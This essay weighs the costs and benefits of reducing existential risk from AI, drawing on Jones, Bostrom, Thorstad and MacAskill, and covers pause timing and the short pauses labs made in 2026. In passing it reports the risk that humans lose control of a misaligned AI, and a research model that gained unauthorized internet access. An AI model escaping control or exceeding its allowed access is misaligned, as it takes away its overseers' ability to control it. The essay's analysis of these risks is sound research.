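The case for preventing catastrophes is easier to make to rich countries' governments, because they pay far more to save a life than malaria charities do. The $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley propose passes the US government's usual cost-benefit test even when only Americans alive today count.

Their case starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Each American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

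Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply that the benefits to living Americans alone would justify the $10 billion for AI safety and governance if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, or about one in 50,000.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this test even if future generations matter enormously. A policy that gave overwhelming weight to those generations could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as such a policy. Countries could also share the costs. On the cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it might be worthwhile for a coalition.

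Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people should pay if they care only about themselves. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison shows that people will accept large costs to avoid a risk of this kind, though Jones doesn't claim that the response to Covid was the right size. He also uses the value that US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

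In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for several years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them as much good as consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this happens when

*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

Here δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption, and η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. With a risk of 1% and η at 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on safety.

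Nobody has measured η. In the full model, Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If the danger is ten years away, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the runs, and the average was 8.1%. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. One per cent of US GDP is over $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones considers the best amount far larger than current spending.

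These amounts are probably too high, because the model seems to include ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. At a GDP of $85,000 per head, spending 15.8% for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. If all ten years of costs are counted, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety under Jones's main assumptions, and the best amount to spend is zero. Well under half of his random runs would then justify any spending.

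Spending on prevention can still be worthwhile if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but these estimates weren't limited to the next ten years. At a 5% risk, the first dollar spent buys about $2 worth of safety.

### How much does $1 billion have to achieve?

We can compare the government's test with the health charities' record by asking how much $1 billion must lower the chance that everyone now alive dies to meet each standard. At $4,500 a life, $1 billion saves about 220,000 people through health charities, or 13 million life-years. Spending it on preventing catastrophe does equally well if it lowers the chance of losing the world's 270 billion remaining life-years by 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. To pass the government's test, it must lower the chance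 by about 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million, based on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures and counting only living Americans.

Matching the health charities is about 50 times harder than meeting the government's standard. The government is willing to pay $7 million to save a life, while a charity can save one for $4,500. This difference outweighs the fact that the government's calculation leaves out the 96% of people who live in other countries.

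The published assumptions about what $1 billion can achieve differ by a factor of about 3,000. The table converts them to the same unit.

| Assumption | Cut in risk per $1 billion (percentage points) | Passes the government's test? | Beats health charities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, with a 1% risk | 0.00001 | No | No |
| Lewis, with a yearly risk of 0.01% | 0.0001 | Borderline | No |
| Shulman and Thornley's whole package | 0.00014 | Yes | No |
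| Lewis, with a yearly risk of 1% | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| The 2022 calculation for AI | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |

A government can justify some AI safety work on fairly pessimistic assumptions, though not on Jones's. Omar needs the optimistic assumptions to justify choosing AI safety work over mosquito nets.

Longer lives would make only a modest difference to this choice. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) points out that if technology greatly extends life, people alive now could have very long futures to lose. Suppose everyone who survives until 2050 lives another 1,000 years. A death in an AI catastrophe then takes away about 30 times as many years as before, but a child who dies of malaria this year loses those centuries too. The child no longer has far more years to lose than a victim of the catastrophe, so the required cut in risk falls from 0.005 to about 0.003 percentage points.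 Life extension matters more to the question of when to release advanced AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Jones have both modelled.

### Can the case survive low estimates and guesswork?

On Omar's view, someone who thinks the risk is very low has a good reason to prefer health charities. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. If such a system would usually leave people alone, the risk to Omar's 8.3 billion people is smaller than the chance of losing control. But the experts' lowest figures assume that AI in 2030 will be no more than a capable assistant to human workers, which looks unlikely given how often forecasters have underestimated progress so far.

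Very high estimates of extinction risk can also weaken the case. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient and so gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it. Removing one danger adds fewer years of life if others will probably kill us anyway. For Omar this effect is small at moderate levels of risk. A constant 1% yearly risk reduces the average person's expected remaining life from 32.5 to about 26 years, but a project that cuts the risk by a fixed share removes a hundred times as much risk as it would at 0.01%. At 10% a year, expected remaining life falls to about eight years. The argument is strongest if most of the danger is beyond anyone's control.

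The guesses about effectiveness are a bigger problem. Many high-quality studies support GiveWell's programmes, so its cost estimates are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the AI estimates could be. If Omar compares a well-tested charity with twenty speculative projects and picks whichever has the highest estimate, he will often pick the project whose estimate is most exaggerated. Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, which might add to the danger. Omar should therefore fund a speculative project only if it looks several times better than a health charity.

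Some measures may clear such a bar easily. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who makes an AI company move computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early in an 18-month period of very rapid progress. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The probability that humans permanently lose control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. If losing control meant that everyone died, an 11-point reduction would save as many life-years as giving about $2 trillion to health charities at their present costs. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates of real probabilities. A donor can't order such a transfer, so the effect of $1 billion depends on how much it raises the chance that a regulator will.

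## Should AI be slowed down if only people alive today count?

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might save many of them, so slowing its development could mean more deaths. Someone who values future generations can accept these deaths if the delay makes a long future more likely. The choice is harder for someone who counts only people alive now, because they would die during a delay as well as in a catastrophe.

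### When is launching better than never launching?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people with Omar's view should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The average person has about 40 years left. Suppose that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch today kills everyone with probability x, it gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, compared with 40 years if nobody ever launches. Launching is better if

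*x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%*

Taking a 97% risk is still a terrible choice if waiting would lower it. Similarly, a patient who prefers dangerous surgery to certain death may prefer to wait for a better surgeon.

The 97% break-even risk also assumes that distant years count fully. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years count as about 33 years and the 40 years as about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. At the economists' median pure time preference of 0.5%, the break-even risk is 81%.

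### How long should people wait?

Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk while people wait. His formula for the best wait uses these symbols:

- t\* is the best wait in years.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- r is the speed at which safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by a share g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives r = 0.105.

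After a wait of t years, the average person's expected remaining life is

*(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁*

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the wait that makes the total as large as possible:

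*t\* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. For an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the expression is 0.2 × 0.130/0.0243 ≈ 1.07. Dividing its natural logarithm, 0.071, by 0.105 gives a best delay of 0.7 years, or about eight months. If the initial risk is 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years.

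In both cases the launch happens when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that point, waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year and miss the benefits of a successful launch.

A discount rate ρ changes (m₀ + r) in the formula to (m₀ + ρ + r). At a rate of 0.5%, the waits are 1.0 and 9.7 years. At 3%, they grow to 2.6 and 11.3 years, because the centuries that people hope to gain count for less while the danger of dying soon counts for almost as much as before.

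The assumed pace of safety work matters more than the discount rate. The table uses an initial risk of 50% and no discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

On Omar's view, someone who thinks safety research is nearly hopeless should launch AI at once, even with a 50% chance that it kills everyone, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. That pace depends on how much money and talent go into the research, so a funder can change it.

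### Does the model exaggerate the cost of waiting?

The formula uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, the rate that gives people an average of 40 remaining years. In a population of 8.3 billion, that would be about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75%, because most people are young enough to survive the next decade.

Using the actual death rate of 0.75% in the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years for an initial risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 20 years for a risk of 50%. These waits are slightly too long, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but for the 20% case about ten years is much closer to the correct wait than eight months. On Omar's view, then, the case for waiting is stronger than Bostrom's main results suggest.

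It is strong enough to justify waiting only at some levels of risk. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once is best with either death rate. Five per cent is the experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress. The safety leaders' median was 25%, though they answered a different question. At a 25% risk that everyone dies, the best wait is about 13 years with the real death rate. Someone with Omar's ethics could reasonably oppose or support a long delay, depending on whose forecast they trust.

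### Better lives, caution and the worst off

Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, and that people may be averse to gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He represents this aversion with a typical figure from health economics, by which a life ten times as long is worth about 5.5 times as much. The table uses his original death rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

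| | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A higher discount rate can shorten the wait before launch instead of lengthening it if life afterwards would be better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. For an initial risk of 50%, discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% give waits of 10.4, 11.3 and 12.5 years if life after launch is only longer, but 7.7, 6.7 and 5.7 years if it is also twice as good. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, it would be better to wait whenever the risk is above 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and risk that falls by 10% a year.

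Different people should also want different launch dates. Under the undiscounted formula, someone with five years left to live could accept a 65% risk today. A healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next few years and can wait until the risk is much lower. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

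The opposite conclusion follows if about 70 years is a full life and later years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because elderly people seem to reject it too. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

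### Why a pause should come late

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant pace. Until superintelligence is possible, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have a superintelligent system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Progress should therefore be fast at first and slow down as the easier problems run out.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after superintelligence becomes possible, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years cut a 20% risk to about 10%. A 1.3-year pause is best for initial risks of both 20% and 50% when the calculation includes the discount rate, better life and risk aversion. Without those three adjustments, and with the real death rate, the best pause is still 1.3 years for a 20% risk but 6.3 years for a 50% risk.

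If a pause after that point is so productive, reaching that point sooner may be worthwhile. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. In the model, the best choice would be to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With no discounting and the real death rate, a weak case for hurrying remains at a 20% risk but disappears at 50%.

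Someone who plans to pause late needs to know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, and the system fails each one with a probability equal to its current risk. Decision-makers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing adds at most 3.6% in his scenarios, partly because he assumes that tests are rare and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Better tests would help more, but only if decision-makers would delay a launch because of the results.

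### Growth against extinction

Jones approached the question through economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version, a planner runs an AI that raises consumption by a share g each year and has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. The planner can switch it off at any time, after which growth and danger both stop. The best moment to switch it off is when

*value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g/δ*

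Americans currently value a year of life at about six times average yearly consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they lose more by dying. If the AI gives 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, they should stop using it when the ratio reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, they should never start, because growth divided by risk is only 5 and the ratio is already about six. The discount rate makes no difference in this version, because all the growth and danger come at the start.

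How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on μ from Ramsey's discounting rule, which measures how fast extra money loses its value.

| μ | How long to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 years | 3.8 times today's | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Here, raising μ from HM Treasury's 1 to its reviewers' 1.25 reduces the acceptable chance of extinction from a third to an eighth. If μ is 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, so an AI that made everyone infinitely rich would justify any risk short of certain death.

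People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more money, but much more reason to do so for a longer life. In Jones's model, lives that AI adds offset lives lost to extinction one for one. If AI made the population grow half a percentage point faster each year, a 1% extinction risk would count as 0.5%. Omar would count only the part of this growth that comes from people alive today living longer.

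Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's model to a six-month pause before an AI that would bring 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk. If safety work during the pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, the pause raises welfare by 3.27% in the most favourable case and lowers it by about 0.4% in some others. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for a related calculation of how long a pause should last. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

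These figures cover only pauses that delay growth and slightly lower the risk. Houlden's model leaves out cures for disease, which are Omar's main reason to hurry, and a burst of safety progress late in development, which is his main reason to pause.

### If future generations count too

Bostrom argued in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that a view that counts everyone who might ever live can favor very long delays. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 100 years. Ruth could accept a delay of up to a century for that reduction in risk, even if life before superintelligence were worth nothing.

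Ruth shouldn't wait indefinitely, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year. The future is so long that Ruth can ignore the years lost to waiting, so we can replace m₀ with 0.001 and m₁ with zero in the formula. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, Ruth should wait 29 years if the risk starts at 20% and 38 years if it starts at 50%. This assumes that a future run by AIs after human extinction would be worthless.

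Ruth and Omar disagree less than these dates make it seem. Under Bostrom's undiscounted model with a 20% risk, the ideal wait of eight months raises Omar's life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,121. Waiting five years lowers it to 1,094, a loss of only about 2%, and cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 12%, which matters enormously to Ruth.

One reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* did a similar calculation for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. At a starting risk of 20%, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. The wait grew by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's basic table. People who care only a little about what happens after them can therefore favour a much longer delay than the model gives, even if they don't adopt Ruth's view.

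### What do people alive today actually want?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores their preferences. In his view, an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and many people want humanity to continue after they die. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population consents, and notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

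Bostrom replied to similar criticism from readers that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a "moral parliament" of ethical views, and he wanted to work out what it implies. He agreed that caring about one's children is a reason to wait, but added that caring about one's parents is a reason to hurry. He also thinks governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they weighed everyone who might ever live equally.

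That last comparison doesn't settle the matter, because many views fall between the two extremes. The evidence on where most people stand is mixed. In the same discussion, a reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But a view that respects what living people want has to count whatever concern they have for humanity's survival, and the reader's calculation shows that even a little concern is enough to change the date. Häggström's point about consent matters even if the forecasts are right, because nobody could opt out of this launch the way a patient can refuse risky surgery.

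### Would superintelligence really make people live longer?

The strongest reason for Omar to hurry is the promise of a very long life. Bostrom assumed 1,400 years, a figure he told readers he had chosen somewhat arbitrarily. Raising it to a million years would not make an immediate launch best in nearly every case, though one reader suspected it would. Even with no deaths at all after launch, the undiscounted formula gives waits of about five months for a 20% risk and 9.1 years for a 50% risk.

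Assuming a shorter life after launch makes much more difference. If people could expect 60 more years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the break-even risk for launching at all would fall from 97% to 33%. The best waits would be 11 and 20 years, even with the exaggerated death rate.

The break-even risk also depends on who gets the treatment. If only 1% of people could afford to live another 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 54 years and the break-even risk only 25%. Critics also object that doctors might find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait better. In his scenario with the 1.3-year pause, if the death rate fell to its post-launch level just as superintelligence became possible, the best pause at a 50% risk would lengthen to 6.3 years. He doesn't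 estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so Omar can't use the model to decide how much to count on it.

For a funder, this makes research on ageing a possible complement to slowing AI down. It could save lives whether or not AI is delayed, and if there is a delay, fewer people would die during it.

### The pauses of 2026

A real pause may have effects that changing a date in a model doesn't capture. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come so early that people dismiss later warnings, or it could push the work into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when development resumes. He thinks the least risky kind is a voluntary pause by a company that is ahead of its competitors. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so a company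 that leads by only a few months can't pause for long.

Two leading companies have recently tried short pauses. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August 2026, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

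On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

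Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress in the final stage, between having superintelligence and releasing it. Both companies paused earlier, during development, so they could not yet benefit from that burst. Their pauses may also have little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. In a December 2026 response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

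Omar also loses little from a delay that short. If superintelligence would have prevented every death and arrives two to three days later, between 340,000 and 510,000 more people die. To save as many people in expectation, the delay must cut the chance that everyone dies by roughly one in 20,000, about the same cut that $1 billion must achieve to match the health charities. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, 2.5 extra days of safety research lower it by about one in 7,000, which is more than enough. At a 5% risk falling at the same rate, they lower it by about one in 28,000, which is slightly too little. Anthropic's delay could still be worthwhile at that level of risk if six weeks of work on security and alignment achieve more than 2.5 ordinary days of research.

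## What changes when future generations count in full?

If humanity went extinct, Omar would count 8.3 billion lives lost. Ruth also counts future generations, so her total could be thousands of times as large.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that counting future generations in full should change how a society spends its money. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which begins roughly a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill use mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, as their benchmark. They think the best work on the far future does many times more good per dollar because the future could hold so many people. Some of their scenarios include digital minds, meaning conscious AI systems.

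| Future | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10,000 | 10 billion | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10,000 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System, without digital minds | 100 million | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 100 billion | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Any average of the futures in the table depends mostly on the largest one. Philosophers dispute whether tiny chances of enormous outcomes should count for so much, so the calculations below use the smallest future, with 10^14 (100 trillion) lives.

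### Permanent and recoverable losses

In 1984 Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Today the first war would kill 8.2 billion people and the second about 83 million more, so for Omar the second is roughly 1% worse. For Ruth the second is about 12,000 times worse if survivors of the first would rebuild civilisation, because only the second war prevents the 100 trillion future lives.

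Counting future people hardly changes how bad a loss is if the world recovers from it. If a pandemic kills 1% of humanity and society then returns to its earlier path, Ruth and Omar consider it about equally bad. But Omar considers extinction 100 times as bad as that pandemic, while Ruth considers it 1.2 million times as bad. Scams, biased hiring software and most cyberattacks also matter as much to Ruth as before, but much less compared with extinction.

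A recoverable disaster matters more if it might lead to a permanent one. If the pandemic had a one in 1,000 chance of setting off events that ended humanity, the expected loss from that chance alone would be 100 billion lives, over a thousand times the direct death toll.

With these numbers, AI safety work has to achieve far less to pass Ruth's test than Omar's. For Omar, $1 billion of safety spending must lower the risk of extinction by one in 20,000 to match the health charities. For Ruth, one in 450 million is enough, and even under Jones's pessimistic assumption, the spending lowers the risk by far more than that.

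### Why a high risk can weaken the case

An estimate of 100 trillion future lives assumes that humanity will last a million years if it survives the present danger. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) points out that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief that extinction is likely. If the risk of extinction is 20% in this and every later century, humanity probably won't last long whatever we do now.

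Thorstad's model, which extends work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives each century of human life the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of those after it. The project is therefore worth

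*f × r × v/r = f × v*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk means the project removes more danger, but it also shortens the future that the project saves by the same proportion. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely for this century is worth one century.

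Assuming that life keeps getting better doesn't add much to the value of reducing risk. If each century's value grows in a straight line, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half the value of the present century when the risk per century, r, is 20%, and 50 times its value when r is 0.2%. Lowering the risk in every century at once doesn't add much either. When r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

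The way out is to suppose that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the danger lasts N centuries and the future after that is worth V, the value of the project is

*f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V*

The second term usually matters most. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and then by the value of the safe future. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries instead, the same cut is worth three centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.

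*High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the paper, compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but who, if they survive it, will probably live a long time. That person should put a lot of effort into surviving. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad's model changes how much $1 billion must achieve to match the health charities. The table is based on assumptions of 10 billion lives per century and, for Ruth, a 20% risk this century.

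| | Lives that survival is worth | Required cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 8.3 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ruth, if the risk stays at 20% per century | 50 billion | 1 in 230,000 |
| Ruth, if it falls to 1% after this century | 1 trillion | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Ruth, if it falls to 0.01% after this century | 100 trillion | 1 in 450 million |

If the risk never falls, Ruth's test is only about 11 times easier to pass than Omar's. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply that $1 billion cuts the risk by about one in 700,000, which in that case would be too little to beat mosquito nets. It would be more than enough if the risk later fell to 1%. Jones's figure of one in 10 million passes only if the later risk is well below 1%.

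### Would advanced AI end the danger?

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser as well as more powerful. Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the familiar kinds of progress look too weak. For example, uniting the world's large countries into one would give the new government at most 20 times as many citizens to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk, which falls far short of the required change.

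Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their income on safety until the risk approaches zero, because, as in Jones's model, they have more reason to protect their lives. Thorstad rates this economic argument among the best, but objects that new technology causes most of the danger and that safety research can produce dangerous technology. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Countries also have a motive to leave the spending to others.

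Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that AI will end the time of perils, but there are reasons to take it seriously. If superintelligence arrives within a few decades, much of the danger may fall within one century. A government with superintelligent help might be able to suppress dangerous technologies for good. People or digital minds who spread to other star systems would be hard to destroy all at once. But AI will also speed up the invention of weapons, and several rival powers with superintelligent systems might stay in danger for a long time.

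Advanced AI makes a short time of perils more plausible, but mainly in futures where somebody gains lasting control or where settlers spread beyond anyone's reach. Those same developments could preserve bad governments and values. As Ben Millwood pointed out in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), if settling space protects humanity's survival, it may also protect our ideas and social structures. Ruth therefore can't assume the future will be safe without also asking who will be in charge of it.

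### Is survival enough?

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid one, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

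In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of surviving is 80%, and flourishing, meaning the value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the best feasible. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk of catastrophe.

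An estimate as low as 10% can make sense even for a world that has avoided disaster. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, MacAskill describes a future in which a huge population lives very well, without war, for five billion years, but never leaves the Solar System. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, this future achieves almost none of what is possible, because about 10^22 stars are within reach.

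MacAskill is uneasy about this because it implies that a 10% chance of a paradise 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed smaller paradise. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling can refuse the gamble, and might put flourishing at 90%. Removing the risk of catastrophe would then add 18% and perfecting the future only 8%, so survival would again come first. Ruth adds up welfare without a ceiling, so she has to accept both the gamble and the low estimate of flourishing.

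Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Trammell, adds a reason to value survival less. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the possible value. A badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. If a project averts a catastrophe, the chance that the world is badly run is 38/40, or 95%. The future it saves is then worth an expected 1.9% of the possible value, instead of the 10% average across the two worlds. The correlation is made up, but Ruth should expect something like it, since badly run countries and companies are more likely to cause disasters.

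MacAskill and Trammell admit that the case for improving the future may fail because people can do too little to change it. Extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of most attempts to shape values or institutions fade within decades. In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen asks whether the argument depends on values or institutions being locked in soon. MacAskill replies that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely, keep rulers alive, or make settled star systems easy to defend. Mogensen's instinct is that extinction is at least as likely.

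On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight points of survival, since 80% is eight times 10%. If efforts of equal cost could add one point to either, Ruth should choose flourishing as long as the improvement has more than a one in eight chance of lasting and nobody else would have made it later. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Hutchinson's essay, cites the European ban on battery cages for hens. Even if the ban lasts forever, an extra donation to the campaign probably only brought it forward by a few years.

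### Why longtermists moved towards concentration of power

Hutchinson observed in May 2026 that longtermists used to focus on events that would kill everyone, and now worry much more about a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She suggests three changes that could justify the shift. Alignment looks more promising than many people feared, since today's models interpret human wishes fairly well. AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to see an opportunity to seize power, but perhaps too quickly for governments to respond. And the US government is less respectful of the separation of powers than she had expected at this stage.

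Hutchinson also suspects less respectable causes. More people accept the danger of dictatorship than of extinction, so talking about dictatorship helps to build coalitions. She gives somewhat more priority to non-extinction risks than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the people around her.

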